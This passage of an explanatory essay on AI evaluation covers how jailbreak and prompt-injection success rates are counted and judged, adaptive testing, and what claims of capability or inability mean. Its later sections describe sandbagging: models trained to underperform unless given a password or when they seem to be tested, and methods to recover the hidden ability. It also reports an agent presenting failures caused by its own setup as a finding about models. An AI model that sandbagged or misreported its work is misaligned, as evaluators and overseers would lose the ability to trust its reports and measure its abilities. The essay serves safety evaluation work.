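Chouldechova and colleagues also gave a small version of Llama 2 a set of 160 requests without any jailbreak and sampled 50 responses to each, using a setting that made the responses vary widely. For 83% of the requests, the judge counted at least one response as a success. In an earlier comparison of 17 jailbreak methods, which also allowed about 50 tries, the best method scored 88%. The two figures come from different judges, so the five-point gap means little. Anyone who reports the best of many tries should also report the success rate from plain repetition. Llama 2 is obsolete, but more tries raise the chance of at least one success with any model whose responses are sampled at random.

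The number of tries is only one part of the counting rule. Suppose a tester tries three attacks on each of four goals. The first attack achieves goals 1 and 2, the second achieves goal 2, the third achieves goal 3, and none of them achieves goal 4.

| Counting rule | Result |
|---|---|
| Share of attempts that succeed | 4 of 12, or 33% |
| Share of goals that the best single attack achieves | 2 of 4, or 50% |
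| Share of goals that at least one attack achieves | 3 of 4, or 75% |

Researchers have used "attack success rate" for all three rules. Some papers use "Top-1" for the second rule and others use it for the third, and many don't explain their rule clearly enough for a reader to tell which one they used.

### Attempts and scenarios

Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports two of these measures, the share of attempts that succeeded and the share of scenarios the attacker broke. The security firm Gray Swan tested Reflection's new model, Beam, with an automated attacker that made up to 200 attempts at each scenario. Attempts rarely succeeded in any area, but the attacker broke fewer than half of the scenarios on biological and chemical weapons and eventually broke most of those in the other areas, such as hacking and influence operations. The share of successful attempts alone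 would not have shown this difference. That share is also lower for an attacker that tries many unpromising ideas.

The success rate of a single attempt isn't enough to calculate the share of scenarios broken. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports figures from another Gray Swan test. The table compares them with the figures that independent attempts would produce if every scenario were equally hard.

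| Attempts | Measured success against Opus 4.5 | If every try had a 4.7% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| 100 | 63% | 99% |

The measured rate rises more slowly, probably because some scenarios are much harder than others, so that extra attempts at them achieve little.

Because of this variation, the ranking of two systems can reverse as the number of tries grows. Suppose attacks on system X always succeed for 20% of goals and never for the rest, while each try on system Y has a 5% chance of success for any goal.

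| Tries per goal | Goals achieved on X | Goals achieved on Y |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 5% |
| 5 | 20% | 23% |
| 20 | 20% | 64% |
| 100 | 20% | 99% |

Y is safer than X against someone who tries once, but less safe against someone who persists. Chouldechova and colleagues saw a similar effect within one model. When they made its responses more varied, the success rate for a single response stayed at about 20% except at the highest settings, but the rate for the best of 49 responses rose. Many requests became less likely to succeed on any one try, while others went from almost no chance of success to a small one.

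Attack success rates also depend on the setting. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 found no successful prompt injections in 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface, 17.8% of single attempts succeeded, and by the 200th attempt the rate was 78.6%, or 57.1% with extra safeguards. The difference between this 78.6% and the 63% for Opus 4.5 does not show that the newer model was weaker, because the test and the number of attempts both differed.

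### Errors by the judge

Even if two testers use the same counting rule, the judge may make different mistakes on different models. Let α be the true success rate, h the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and f the share of failed attacks that it wrongly counts as successes. For single attempts, the measured rate is on average

hα + f(1 − α).

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems are equally vulnerable and the judge is right 80% of the time on both.

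| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| True success rate, α | 50% | 50% |
| Real successes recognised, h | 76% | 90% |
| Failed attacks wrongly counted, f | 16% | 30% |
| Measured success rate | 46% | 60% |

System B looks 14 points worse only because the judge is more inclined to count its responses as harmful. If people check a sample of the verdicts for each system separately, testers can estimate h and f and solve the formula for α:

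α = (measured rate − f)/(h − f).

This gives 50% for both systems. Checking the judge's overall accuracy would not have revealed the problem.

Changing the judge can also reverse a ranking. In a study that Chouldechova and colleagues cite, a rule-based judge put the attack success rate at 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. An AI judge put it at 64% for Haiku and 36% for Sonnet.

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, found an even larger discrepancy when they tested eight attacks on three small models. One attack ranked first, with a 96.0% success rate, under a judge that only checked for the absence of standard refusal phrases. The same attack ranked last, at 2.7%, under an AI judge that also considered whether the response was specific and convincing. On one of the models, 31 of the 50 responses examined had translated the request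 instead of answering it.

Repeated tries also give the judge more chances to raise a false alarm. Nguyen and colleagues tested Llama 2 on 50 unaltered requests. With one response per request, both of their judges reported a 0% success rate. With 100 responses per request, the refusal-phrase judge counted every request as a success, while the AI judge counted half of them. An informal check by one of the researchers put the figure at about 42%. Repetition did bring out harmful responses, but the measured success rate depended on the judge.

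The goals may be badly chosen. The 160 requests in the repetition experiment came from a published set of supposedly harmful prompts, one of which asks for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues compared the ten prompts about political activities with the OpenAI policy they were meant to violate. Answering one of them would clearly break the policy, answering two clearly would not, and the other seven were borderline. A model that answers more of these prompts isn't necessarily less safe.

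### What equal effort can mean

Testers who want a fair comparison often say that each model should face the same effort, which could mean the same attacks, the same budget or the same skill.

Testing every model with the same attacks, as FAR.AI's leaderboard did, shows how well the models resist existing attacks, but the result depends on where those attacks came from. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made more than 271,000 attempts against 13 models. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% to 8.5%. Attacks developed on the most robust models worked on others 44–81% of the time, but attacks developed on weak models rarely worked on stronger ones. A shared set of attacks developed mainly on weak models would therefore make strong models look almost invulnerable.

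Giving attackers the same budget and letting them adapt to each model shows what an attacker with those resources could achieve against it. But the same amount of money can buy different numbers of queries. If one developer charges a cent per query and another charges ten cents, an attacker with $100 gets 10,000 tries at the first model and 1,000 at the second. Giving attackers equal money is better for predicting which model a criminal would choose, while giving them equal queries is better for studying how the models respond.

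Nguyen and colleagues show how sensitive results are to the number of responses allowed per request. One attack succeeded on 64% of requests with up to 25 responses each, while another succeeded on 32% with a single response. When both could use up to five responses, the first attack's success rate fell to 16% and the second's rose to 66%. The number of responses may not explain the whole reversal, because the change also reduced the first attack from five lines of search to one. The new limit also didn't equalise computation, since the first attack makes additional calls to a model to plan its next try.

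Holding attackers' skill constant shows which model is harder for attackers of that ability to break. Running the same attacking program on every model doesn't guarantee equal skill. Gray Swan had trained its prompt-injection attacker against Claude models, so the attacker may have learned tricks that work unusually well on Claude, which would make other models look safer than they are. Reflection therefore advises caution in comparing results across models. Training a new attacker for each model with the same resources removes this advantage, although the training method may still suit some models better.

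Human experts create a similar problem because they learn from one model to the next. If they always attack the older model first, that practice may reduce the hours they need for the newer one. Testers can reduce this bias by having half of the experts start with each model. An open competition offers less control, since the strongest participants may prefer the hardest targets.

### Exams that give everyone different questions

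Different tests can still produce comparable results. Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of measuring toxic speech in Canada, where testers need different procedures for English and French but can apply one definition to both. The United States licensing exam for nurses goes further by basing each question on the candidate's earlier answers, so two candidates can see largely different questions and still face the same pass mark.

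The share of correct answers would be useless for this purpose. An adaptive exam gives harder questions to stronger candidates, so many candidates end up getting roughly half of them right. The exam instead relies on item response theory, which describes the chance of a correct answer as

P = 1/(1 + e^(−a(θ − b))).

Here θ is the candidate's ability and b is the question's difficulty, measured on the same scale. The discrimination, a, is a positive number that determines how sharply the question separates strong candidates from weak ones. When ability equals difficulty, P is 50%.

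Suppose Anna gets half of a set of easy questions (all with b = −1) right, and Ben gets half of a set of hard questions (all with b = 1) right. Their estimated abilities are −1 and 1. If a = 1 for all the questions, the formula predicts that Ben would answer 88% of Anna's questions correctly and that she would answer 12% of his.

The exam chooses the next question by calculating how informative each remaining question would be at the current estimate of the candidate's ability. The usual measure is the Fisher information, a²P(1 − P). Suppose the current estimate is 0 and three questions are left.

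| Question | a | b | Chance of a correct answer | Information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −3 | 95% | 0.05 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 50% | 0.25 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 12% | 0.42 |

The exam chooses question 3, which discriminates well enough to be worth more than question 2 even though its difficulty doesn't match the estimate. If this is the first question, and abilities in the population follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, a correct answer raises the most probable ability from 0 to 1. A wrong answer lowers it only to about −0.17, because a wrong answer was already likely. The exam then repeats the calculation with the new estimate.

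*Confident Rankings with Fewer Items* (2026) describes a common stopping rule, which ends the test once the standard error of the estimate falls below a chosen limit. The standard error is roughly 1 divided by the square root of the total information so far. If every question supplied 0.42 units of information, 27 questions would bring the standard error below 0.3.

### Adaptive benchmarks for language models

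Researchers have recently applied the same method to language models, mainly to save money. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) measured how far each model's rank on a test was from the rank expected from other benchmarks. With ten questions per benchmark, the average difference was 10.1 places when questions were selected adaptively and 20.0 when they were selected randomly. With 500 questions, the averages were 8.3 and 9.1, so adaptation made little difference on long tests.

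*Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) estimated models' abilities using 41 of the 5,600 questions in HellaSwag, a test of common sense. The estimates differed from those based on all the questions by an average of 0.157. Ranking models by ability instead of by the share of correct answers moved 23–31% of them by more than ten places, but ten places is a small change among more than 3,000 models.

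In *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026) extended the method to six safety benchmarks, counting a safe response as a correct answer. They estimated a and b from the responses of some models and tested ten others. Where the short test could reach a rank correlation above 0.90 with the full one, it used at least 80% fewer items. On one benchmark with 5,694 items, it used 99.9% fewer, which leaves fewer than ten.

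A correlation of 0.90 is good enough for a rough ranking but not for identifying the best model. If a test of ten models swapped first place with second, third with fourth, and so on, the correlation would still be 0.94. Spagliardi and colleagues also found that short fixed tests, with the same well-chosen items for every model, saved 80–99.8%. Most of the saving therefore seems to come from dropping uninformative items, which a tester can do without adapting the test to each model.

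Item response theory can also separate models that have nearly perfect scores. On one benchmark of 1,000 items, 67 of 77 models responded safely more than 95% of the time, yet their estimated abilities ranged from 1.19 to 6.06. However, a model that scores 99.9% has given only one unsafe response, so a single mistake by the judge could change its estimate considerably.

A test can also adapt its length instead of its questions. In *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing*, Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues (2026) stopped testing each model once its score was precise to within 2.5 points, which cut costs by 80% across 206 models that handle images and text. Ordinary statistical methods become unreliable if testers keep checking the results and stop when they look favorable. With five checks at the usual 5% threshold, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 14%. Arviv and colleagues correct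 for this by requiring stronger evidence at every check.

### Why attacks don't fit on the same scale

Adaptive exams work because examiners know how difficult each question is. They calibrate the questions beforehand by giving them to many other people, with enough overlap to put all the questions on one scale. For tests of language models, there may be few models to calibrate on. Spagliardi and colleagues had between 29 and 82 models per benchmark, and *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) points to research on how such small samples affect the estimates. An attack newly invented against one model has not been calibrated at all.

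Running the new attack on other models doesn't fully solve the problem. The formula assumes that an item has the same difficulty for every model, so a more robust model is always more likely to resist a given attack. But an attack built around a quirk of model A may defeat A every time and never defeat B, even if B is weaker against nearly everything else. No positive a and value of b can describe that attack. The competition's transfer results partly fit a single scale, since attacks that beat strong models usually worked on weaker ones too, but the success rates were 44–81%, so there were many exceptions.

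The way testers select the items matters even more. In an adaptive exam, testers choose each question before they see the answer and count the answer whether it is right or wrong, but in a search for attacks, they discard the inputs that the model handled correctly and report the one that it didn't. In the table of four models that each fail one item in four, the models have equal ability and the items equal difficulty, so under the theory any item has a 25% chance of causing a failure, but a tester who searches for a failure finds one every time. Treating that failure as an ordinary wrong answer would make every model look worse than it is, and the error would be largest for the models that took the longest search.

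Testers can deliberately look for failures and still get comparable failure rates if they control the probability of choosing each item. *Active Testing* (Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues, 2021) applies importance sampling to the choice of test questions, using the same weighting method that Angell and colleagues used for rare failures. Suppose the questions that look hard for a model make up 10% of the pool but half of the test. Each hard-looking question then gets a weight of 0.1/0.5 = 0.2, and each of the other questions gets a weight of 0.9/0.5 = 1.8, so the weighted failure rate estimates the rate on the whole pool.

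Another model can take a different selection of questions from the same pool, chosen to target its likely weaknesses, and the two weighted rates will still be comparable. This requires every question that could matter to have some chance of being selected, so the method can compare models on a pool of known attacks but not on attacks that nobody has invented yet.

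## Claims that a model can or cannot do a task

A tester who wants to know what a model can do usually adapts the test in the model's favour, whereas an attacker adapts it to make the model fail. The tester rewrites the prompt, gives the model a calculator or a web browser, allows more attempts or trains the model a little further, and reports the best result. Researchers call this elicitation.

Let a setup b fix the prompt, the tools, the number of attempts and any extra training, and let B be the set of setups the tester could try. Let T be the problems that make up the task, s(m, b, t) the probability that model m solves problem t under setup b, and c a threshold that the tester states beforehand. People who say that a model "can" or "cannot" do a task may mean any of the following:

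- It can do it under some setup: ∃b ∈ B ∃t ∈ T s(m, b, t) ≥ c.
- It does it reliably: under a setup b₀ chosen in advance, s(m, b₀, t) ≥ c for nearly every t ∈ T, with c close to 1.
- It cannot do it under any setup we could try: ∀b ∈ B ∀t ∈ T s(m, b, t) < c.

For the same c, "cannot under any setup" is the negation of "can under some setup". Like a robustness claim, it covers a whole set, so a single counterexample refutes it.

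To show that a model does a task reliably, a tester has to choose the setup before seeing the results. Suppose three prompts each lead a model to solve a different 100 of 300 problems. A tester who picks the best prompt for each problem afterwards can report that the model solves all 300, but a user who has to settle on one prompt gets only 100 solved. If answers are easy to check, the user can also get all 300 by trying every prompt and keeping the answer that works.

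### What it takes to have a capability

By a simple definition, a model has a capability if it does the task reliably under some setup. This definition is too broad because every solvable problem has a prompt that contains its solution, and a model that copies the solution shows only that it can copy text.

Philosophers have long analysed claims about human abilities in terms of trying, so that "she can swim" means "she would swim if she tried". On the corresponding account of AI models, a model can do a task if, under some setup, its responses are reliably correct whenever they are best explained as attempts at the task. An attempt in this sense doesn't require an intention, and a tester can check for one by changing the input. If a model is attempting multiplication, its answer should change when the numbers change and stay the same when only the wording does.

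Suppose a prompt tells the model to reply "102" to everything and then asks for 17 times 6. The reply is correct, but the model still replies "102" when the tester changes the 6 to a 7. The model was therefore not attempting multiplication, so the tester discards the response. The model's score is its success rate on the responses that remain. If only five of 1,000 remain and four are correct, the score of 80% means little, because the true rate could be from 28% to 99%.

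*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) counts a model as having a capability if it performs well under some "reasonable" prompt, meaning one that doesn't effectively supply the capability. Under this definition, a tester could ask a model to imitate a professional translator, but not paste a French–English dictionary into the prompt. A translation made with the dictionary would still pass the check for attempts, because it changes when the French word changes and stays the same when the request is reworded. To find out whether the model relies on the dictionary, the tester would have to delete some entries and see whether the model can still translate those words. Whether to allow the dictionary also depends on the claim. A tester who wants to know what users could achieve with the model should allow it, because anyone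 can buy a dictionary.

### One success in a thousand tries

On the conditional account, a model that solves a problem once in a thousand tries lacks the capability, because it doesn't solve the problem reliably. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) uses two thresholds to separate problems that a model almost never solves from those it solves reliably. The model's results vary most on problems between the thresholds.

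The practical value of a model that succeeds about once in 1,000 tries depends on whether anyone can recognise a correct answer. About 700 tries give an even chance of at least one success, and 3,000 give a 95% chance. At ten cents each, 3,000 tries cost $300. If answers are easy to check, that is very little for a valuable result or for someone planning serious harm. Without a way to check, the user has about 999 wrong answers for every correct one and can't tell them apart.

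Luck plausibly explains a model's success only if guessing would succeed about as often. If the correct answer is an eight-digit number, a blind guess is right once in 90 million tries, so a model that succeeds once in a thousand is doing far better than guessing. If there are only 1,000 possible answers, the same success rate is no evidence of ability.

If a model tries a thousand different problems once each and solves only one, it may have a small chance of solving any of them, or it may always solve that one and never the others. Running the solved problem many more times will show which.

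### The Jacobian conjecture

In July 2026 a single success refuted many people's expectations about what AI could do in mathematics. The Jacobian conjecture concerns maps that turn a list of numbers into another list of the same length using only addition and multiplication. The Jacobian determinant of such a map measures how much the map stretches volume near each point. The conjecture was that if this determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, the map never sends two different points to the same place and can be reversed by another map of the same kind.

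Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic and Harvard, used Claude Fable 5 to find a counterexample, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*. The mathematician Terence Tao gives the map in full in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), on the blog What's new. It sends (x, y, z) to the three numbers

(1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy),

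y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy),

2x − 3x²y − x³z.

The map's Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere, but the map sends (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all to (−1/4, 0, 0). Readers can check this by hand. For the second point, the last formula gives 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0. Alpöge announced the map on 20 July, and Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) verified it with the proof-checking program Isabelle in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, an entry dated the same day. The conjecture is still open for maps of two variables.

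Solving one open problem shows that the model can do so under some setup, however the problem was chosen. Even if mathematicians had tried the model on a hundred famous conjectures and it had failed on the other 99, it would still be true that there is a problem it solves. Selection would matter only if someone used the result to estimate how often the model solves open problems, because that requires knowing how many others people tried.

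The usual reasons to distrust a success are also weak here. The training data couldn't have contained the answer, since nobody had published one. Luck is very unlikely too. Tao points out that for a typical map of this degree, more than a thousand terms in the determinant would have to cancel, far more than the number of adjustable coefficients, so a brute-force search would probably not have found the answer.

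It is uncertain how much of the work the people did. The announcement credits another mathematician, Akhil Mathew, with prompting the question, and Claude Fable with work that led to the map. The result therefore supports a claim about what the model can do when working with expert mathematicians. Claiming that the model could have done it alone would require examining their exchanges with it or running the problem again without their help.

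### Work that has to be right every time

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, tests something closer to reliability by giving models tasks from its own staff's work and grading the results as it would grade an employee's. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) describes an October round with six models and 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the grading criteria on average. Epoch would have rejected or sent back every piece of work if a person had submitted it.

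In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six newer models. Again, none met the employee standard, not even the two at the top of Epoch's general index of capabilities.

These results are consistent with the counterexample. A mathematician can throw away any number of failed attempts and keep the one that works, since checking it takes minutes. An employer needs most pieces of work to be acceptable, and finding the mistakes in a research report can take nearly as long as writing it.

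One of the mistakes was a false claim that models could not do a task. Epoch asked GPT-6 Astra to run a pilot experiment on other models, and GPT-6 Astra set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' capabilities, though its own setup had caused them.

### Following a list of failures

A single failure is weak evidence that a model cannot do a task, because another setup might have worked. Suppose 5% of the prompts a tester might write would get the model to do the task. Twenty prompts chosen at random would all fail 36% of the time, and the tester would need 59 to bring that chance below 5%. Extra prompts help less if they are all variations on one idea.

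A long list of failures has the same weakness if people chose the problems because a model failed them. The length of the list depends on how long people searched, and each item records what one model did under one setup on one date. Epoch's tests show how such a list can become outdated, although the tasks changed between rounds.

| Date | Tasks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | Parts of the job of one researcher, Anson Ho | AI failed all of them |
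| October 2026 | A larger collection from across Epoch | Best average 65% of the criteria; one task removed because a model could now do it |
| November 2026 | Epoch work tasks, with newer models | No model met the employee standard |

Epoch removed the task of making a basic chart. Claude Fable 5.1 now makes an acceptable one on the first try most of the time, and Epoch has partly automated this step. Hong and colleagues disclose the removal, but it affects how to read the result. If testers remove tasks from a list as soon as a model can do them, models will fail everything left on the list, however many tasks they have learned to do. A better record would keep the chart task and give the date a model first passed it.

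Other failures have disappeared quickly. According to Mantell and Stewart, the best models struggled to beat the strategy game Slay the Spire, but six months later they won more than 90% of runs at its basic difficulty. Humanity's Last Exam began as a collection of questions that leading models got wrong, and by August 2026 the best model scored 55.5%. This is a stricter comparison because the questions stayed the same. These cases show that the failure of every model so far is a poor reason to believe that no model can do a task, though they don't prove that models will eventually do everything on such lists.

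### Experiments with hidden abilities

To find out how much a tester might be missing, researchers build models that sandbag, meaning they underperform on tasks they can do. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) describes two standard ways to produce sandbagging: telling the model in the prompt to underperform, and training it to do well only when the prompt contains a trigger, such as a password.

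Greenblatt and colleagues used the password method in 2024. In one experiment, they trained a seven-billion-parameter model to write good code when it saw the password and to imitate a much weaker one-billion-parameter model when it didn't. They then tried to recover the hidden performance by training the model further without the password.

| What the tester had | What training recovered |
|---|---|
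| One correct example, on tasks with long answers | Often most of the hidden performance |
| A few hundred correct answers to multiple-choice questions | Most of the hidden performance |
| Examples written by a weaker model | More than the weaker model's own level, but often far less than the hidden level |
| No examples, only a way to grade answers | Most of it for coding and for criticising code, if the visible answers were good enough to start with; much less for mathematics |

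Training on one locked subject usually unlocked others too, even when each had its own password, but training on a subject that the researchers had never locked did little to unlock them.

Grading alone fails when the model's visible answers are too poor, because training has no good answers to reinforce. One of the methods drew 640 answers per round and trained on the best 64. If one visible answer in 10,000 is correct, 94% of rounds will contain no correct answer.

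These experiments are awkward for the conditional account of capability. The account gives the right verdict in principle, since the model reliably succeeds when the prompt contains the password. But an auditor who doesn't know the password sees the answers of a weaker model. Those answers change with the problem, as real attempts do, so they would probably pass the check for attempts, and the auditor would wrongly conclude that the model had tried and failed. If the password is a random string of twelve characters, the auditor has no realistic chance of guessing it. A setup in which the model succeeds can therefore exist without our being able to find it, just as a hash function can have collisions that we can't feasibly find.

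Successful safety training raises a different problem for the conditional account. A model that refused to write hate speech under every possible prompt might still succeed if it tried, so it would have the ability under the conditional account, even though nobody could ever use it. Supporters of the account can add a requirement that the model have some likely way of producing the result. A safety tester would also want to know how little retraining it takes to remove the refusals.

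### Searching inside the model

More recent work tries to release hidden abilities without retraining. Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026), in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, change the model's internal activity while it is answering. At a given layer of the network, this activity is a long list of numbers, h. They compare its average when the model answers honestly with its average when it underperforms, which gives a direction v of length 1. They then replace the part of h that lies along v with its honest value t*:

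h → h − (h · v)v + t*v.

In one small model, the value along v was −28 when the model was locked and +68 when it was unlocked. As the researchers raised the value, accuracy hardly changed at first, then jumped at roughly +31, about 61% of the way from locked to unlocked. This is why a weaker intervention can make it look as if the model has no hidden ability. A push of 50 would raise the value only to +22, below the jump, and setting it to zero recovered only 26% of the hidden performance. Hofstätter and colleagues had concluded in 2025 that adjusting a model's activity doesn't bring out hidden abilities. Le and colleagues overturned this for multiple-choice questions, partly by using the same locked models.

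The table shows how much of the gap between locked and honest performance the method closed. Figures above 100% mean the model did slightly better than it did in its honest state.

| Model | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|
| Eleven password-locked models, multiple-choice questions | 94–101% |
| Hofstätter and colleagues' locked Mistral-7B-Instruct | 99% |
| Hofstätter and colleagues' locked Gemma-2-9B | 44% |
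| A model that learned by trial and error to fail when it seemed to be facing a test | 99% |
| Models with "circuit breakers", which scramble the activity again at every step | No recovery |

For the password-locked models, the honest value came from runs with the password, and an auditor who had the password could just type it. The method is more useful when the auditor can observe honest behaviour in one area and suspects sandbagging in another. For example, a direction fitted on school science questions also got models to reveal hidden knowledge about hazardous topics. But models that underperformed because of a prompt needed a different direction from those that had learned to underperform in training.

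All these figures describe abilities that researchers knew about because they had hidden them. They don't predict how much an ordinary model would improve with better prompts or tools. Greenblatt and colleagues warn that abilities hidden in other ways may be harder to bring out. In a toy experiment, unlocking models that had been locked from the start of their training took two to four times as much data as unlocking models locked afterwards. Le and colleagues' method succeeded on all eleven of their models, but even if those were a random sample of sandbagging models, the method could still miss up to 24% of such models, at the usual 95% confidence level.

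Retraining can also overstate what a model could already do, because it can teach the model something new. If a model programs well after training on one worked example, it almost certainly had the skill already, since one example is too little to teach programming. If the training used 100,000 examples, the tester can't tell whether it taught the skill or brought out one the model already had. Giving the same training to a similar model known to lack the skill would help to settle this. The distinction matters less when the developer publishes the weights, since users can then do the training themselves.

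### What a claim of inability should disclose

A few claims of inability have proofs that cover every setup. No prompt can make a model print 10¹⁵ strings if its output can't exceed a million words. For nearly everything else, "cannot" means that a search found nothing, and readers can judge the claim only if they know what the search was. The tester should disclose:

- the exact version of the model, the date, the problems and how the tester selected them, and the rule for counting a success, including any check of the answer key;
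- the prompts, tools, limits on time and text, and number of attempts per problem, with the total cost of the search;
- how often the model refused, ran out of space or gave no real attempt, since these cases reveal little about its ability;
- whether the tester could retrain the model or change its internal activity, and where the correct examples came from;
- the best result under any setup, and whether results were still improving when the search ended;
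- how well the same search recovered an ability that someone had deliberately hidden in a similar model.

Anthropic's 2024 evaluation of Claude 3 for dangerous capabilities used examples written by an earlier Claude model. Greenblatt and colleagues argue that their own results with examples from less capable models weaken the conclusions one can draw from that evaluation. The problem grows as models surpass the people who would otherwise write the examples.

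The test results also limit how strong the claim can be. If a model fails a problem 3,000 times in a row under one setup, its success rate there is probably below one in a thousand. The tester can then say that the model can't reliably solve this problem under this setup. To say that it can't do the task, the tester must also give reasons to expect the same result on other problems and under other setups. Those setups should include anything that people who will have the model could do with it. If a company publishes the weights, the setups must include retraining by outsiders, which a company that keeps the weights on its own servers may be able to leave out.
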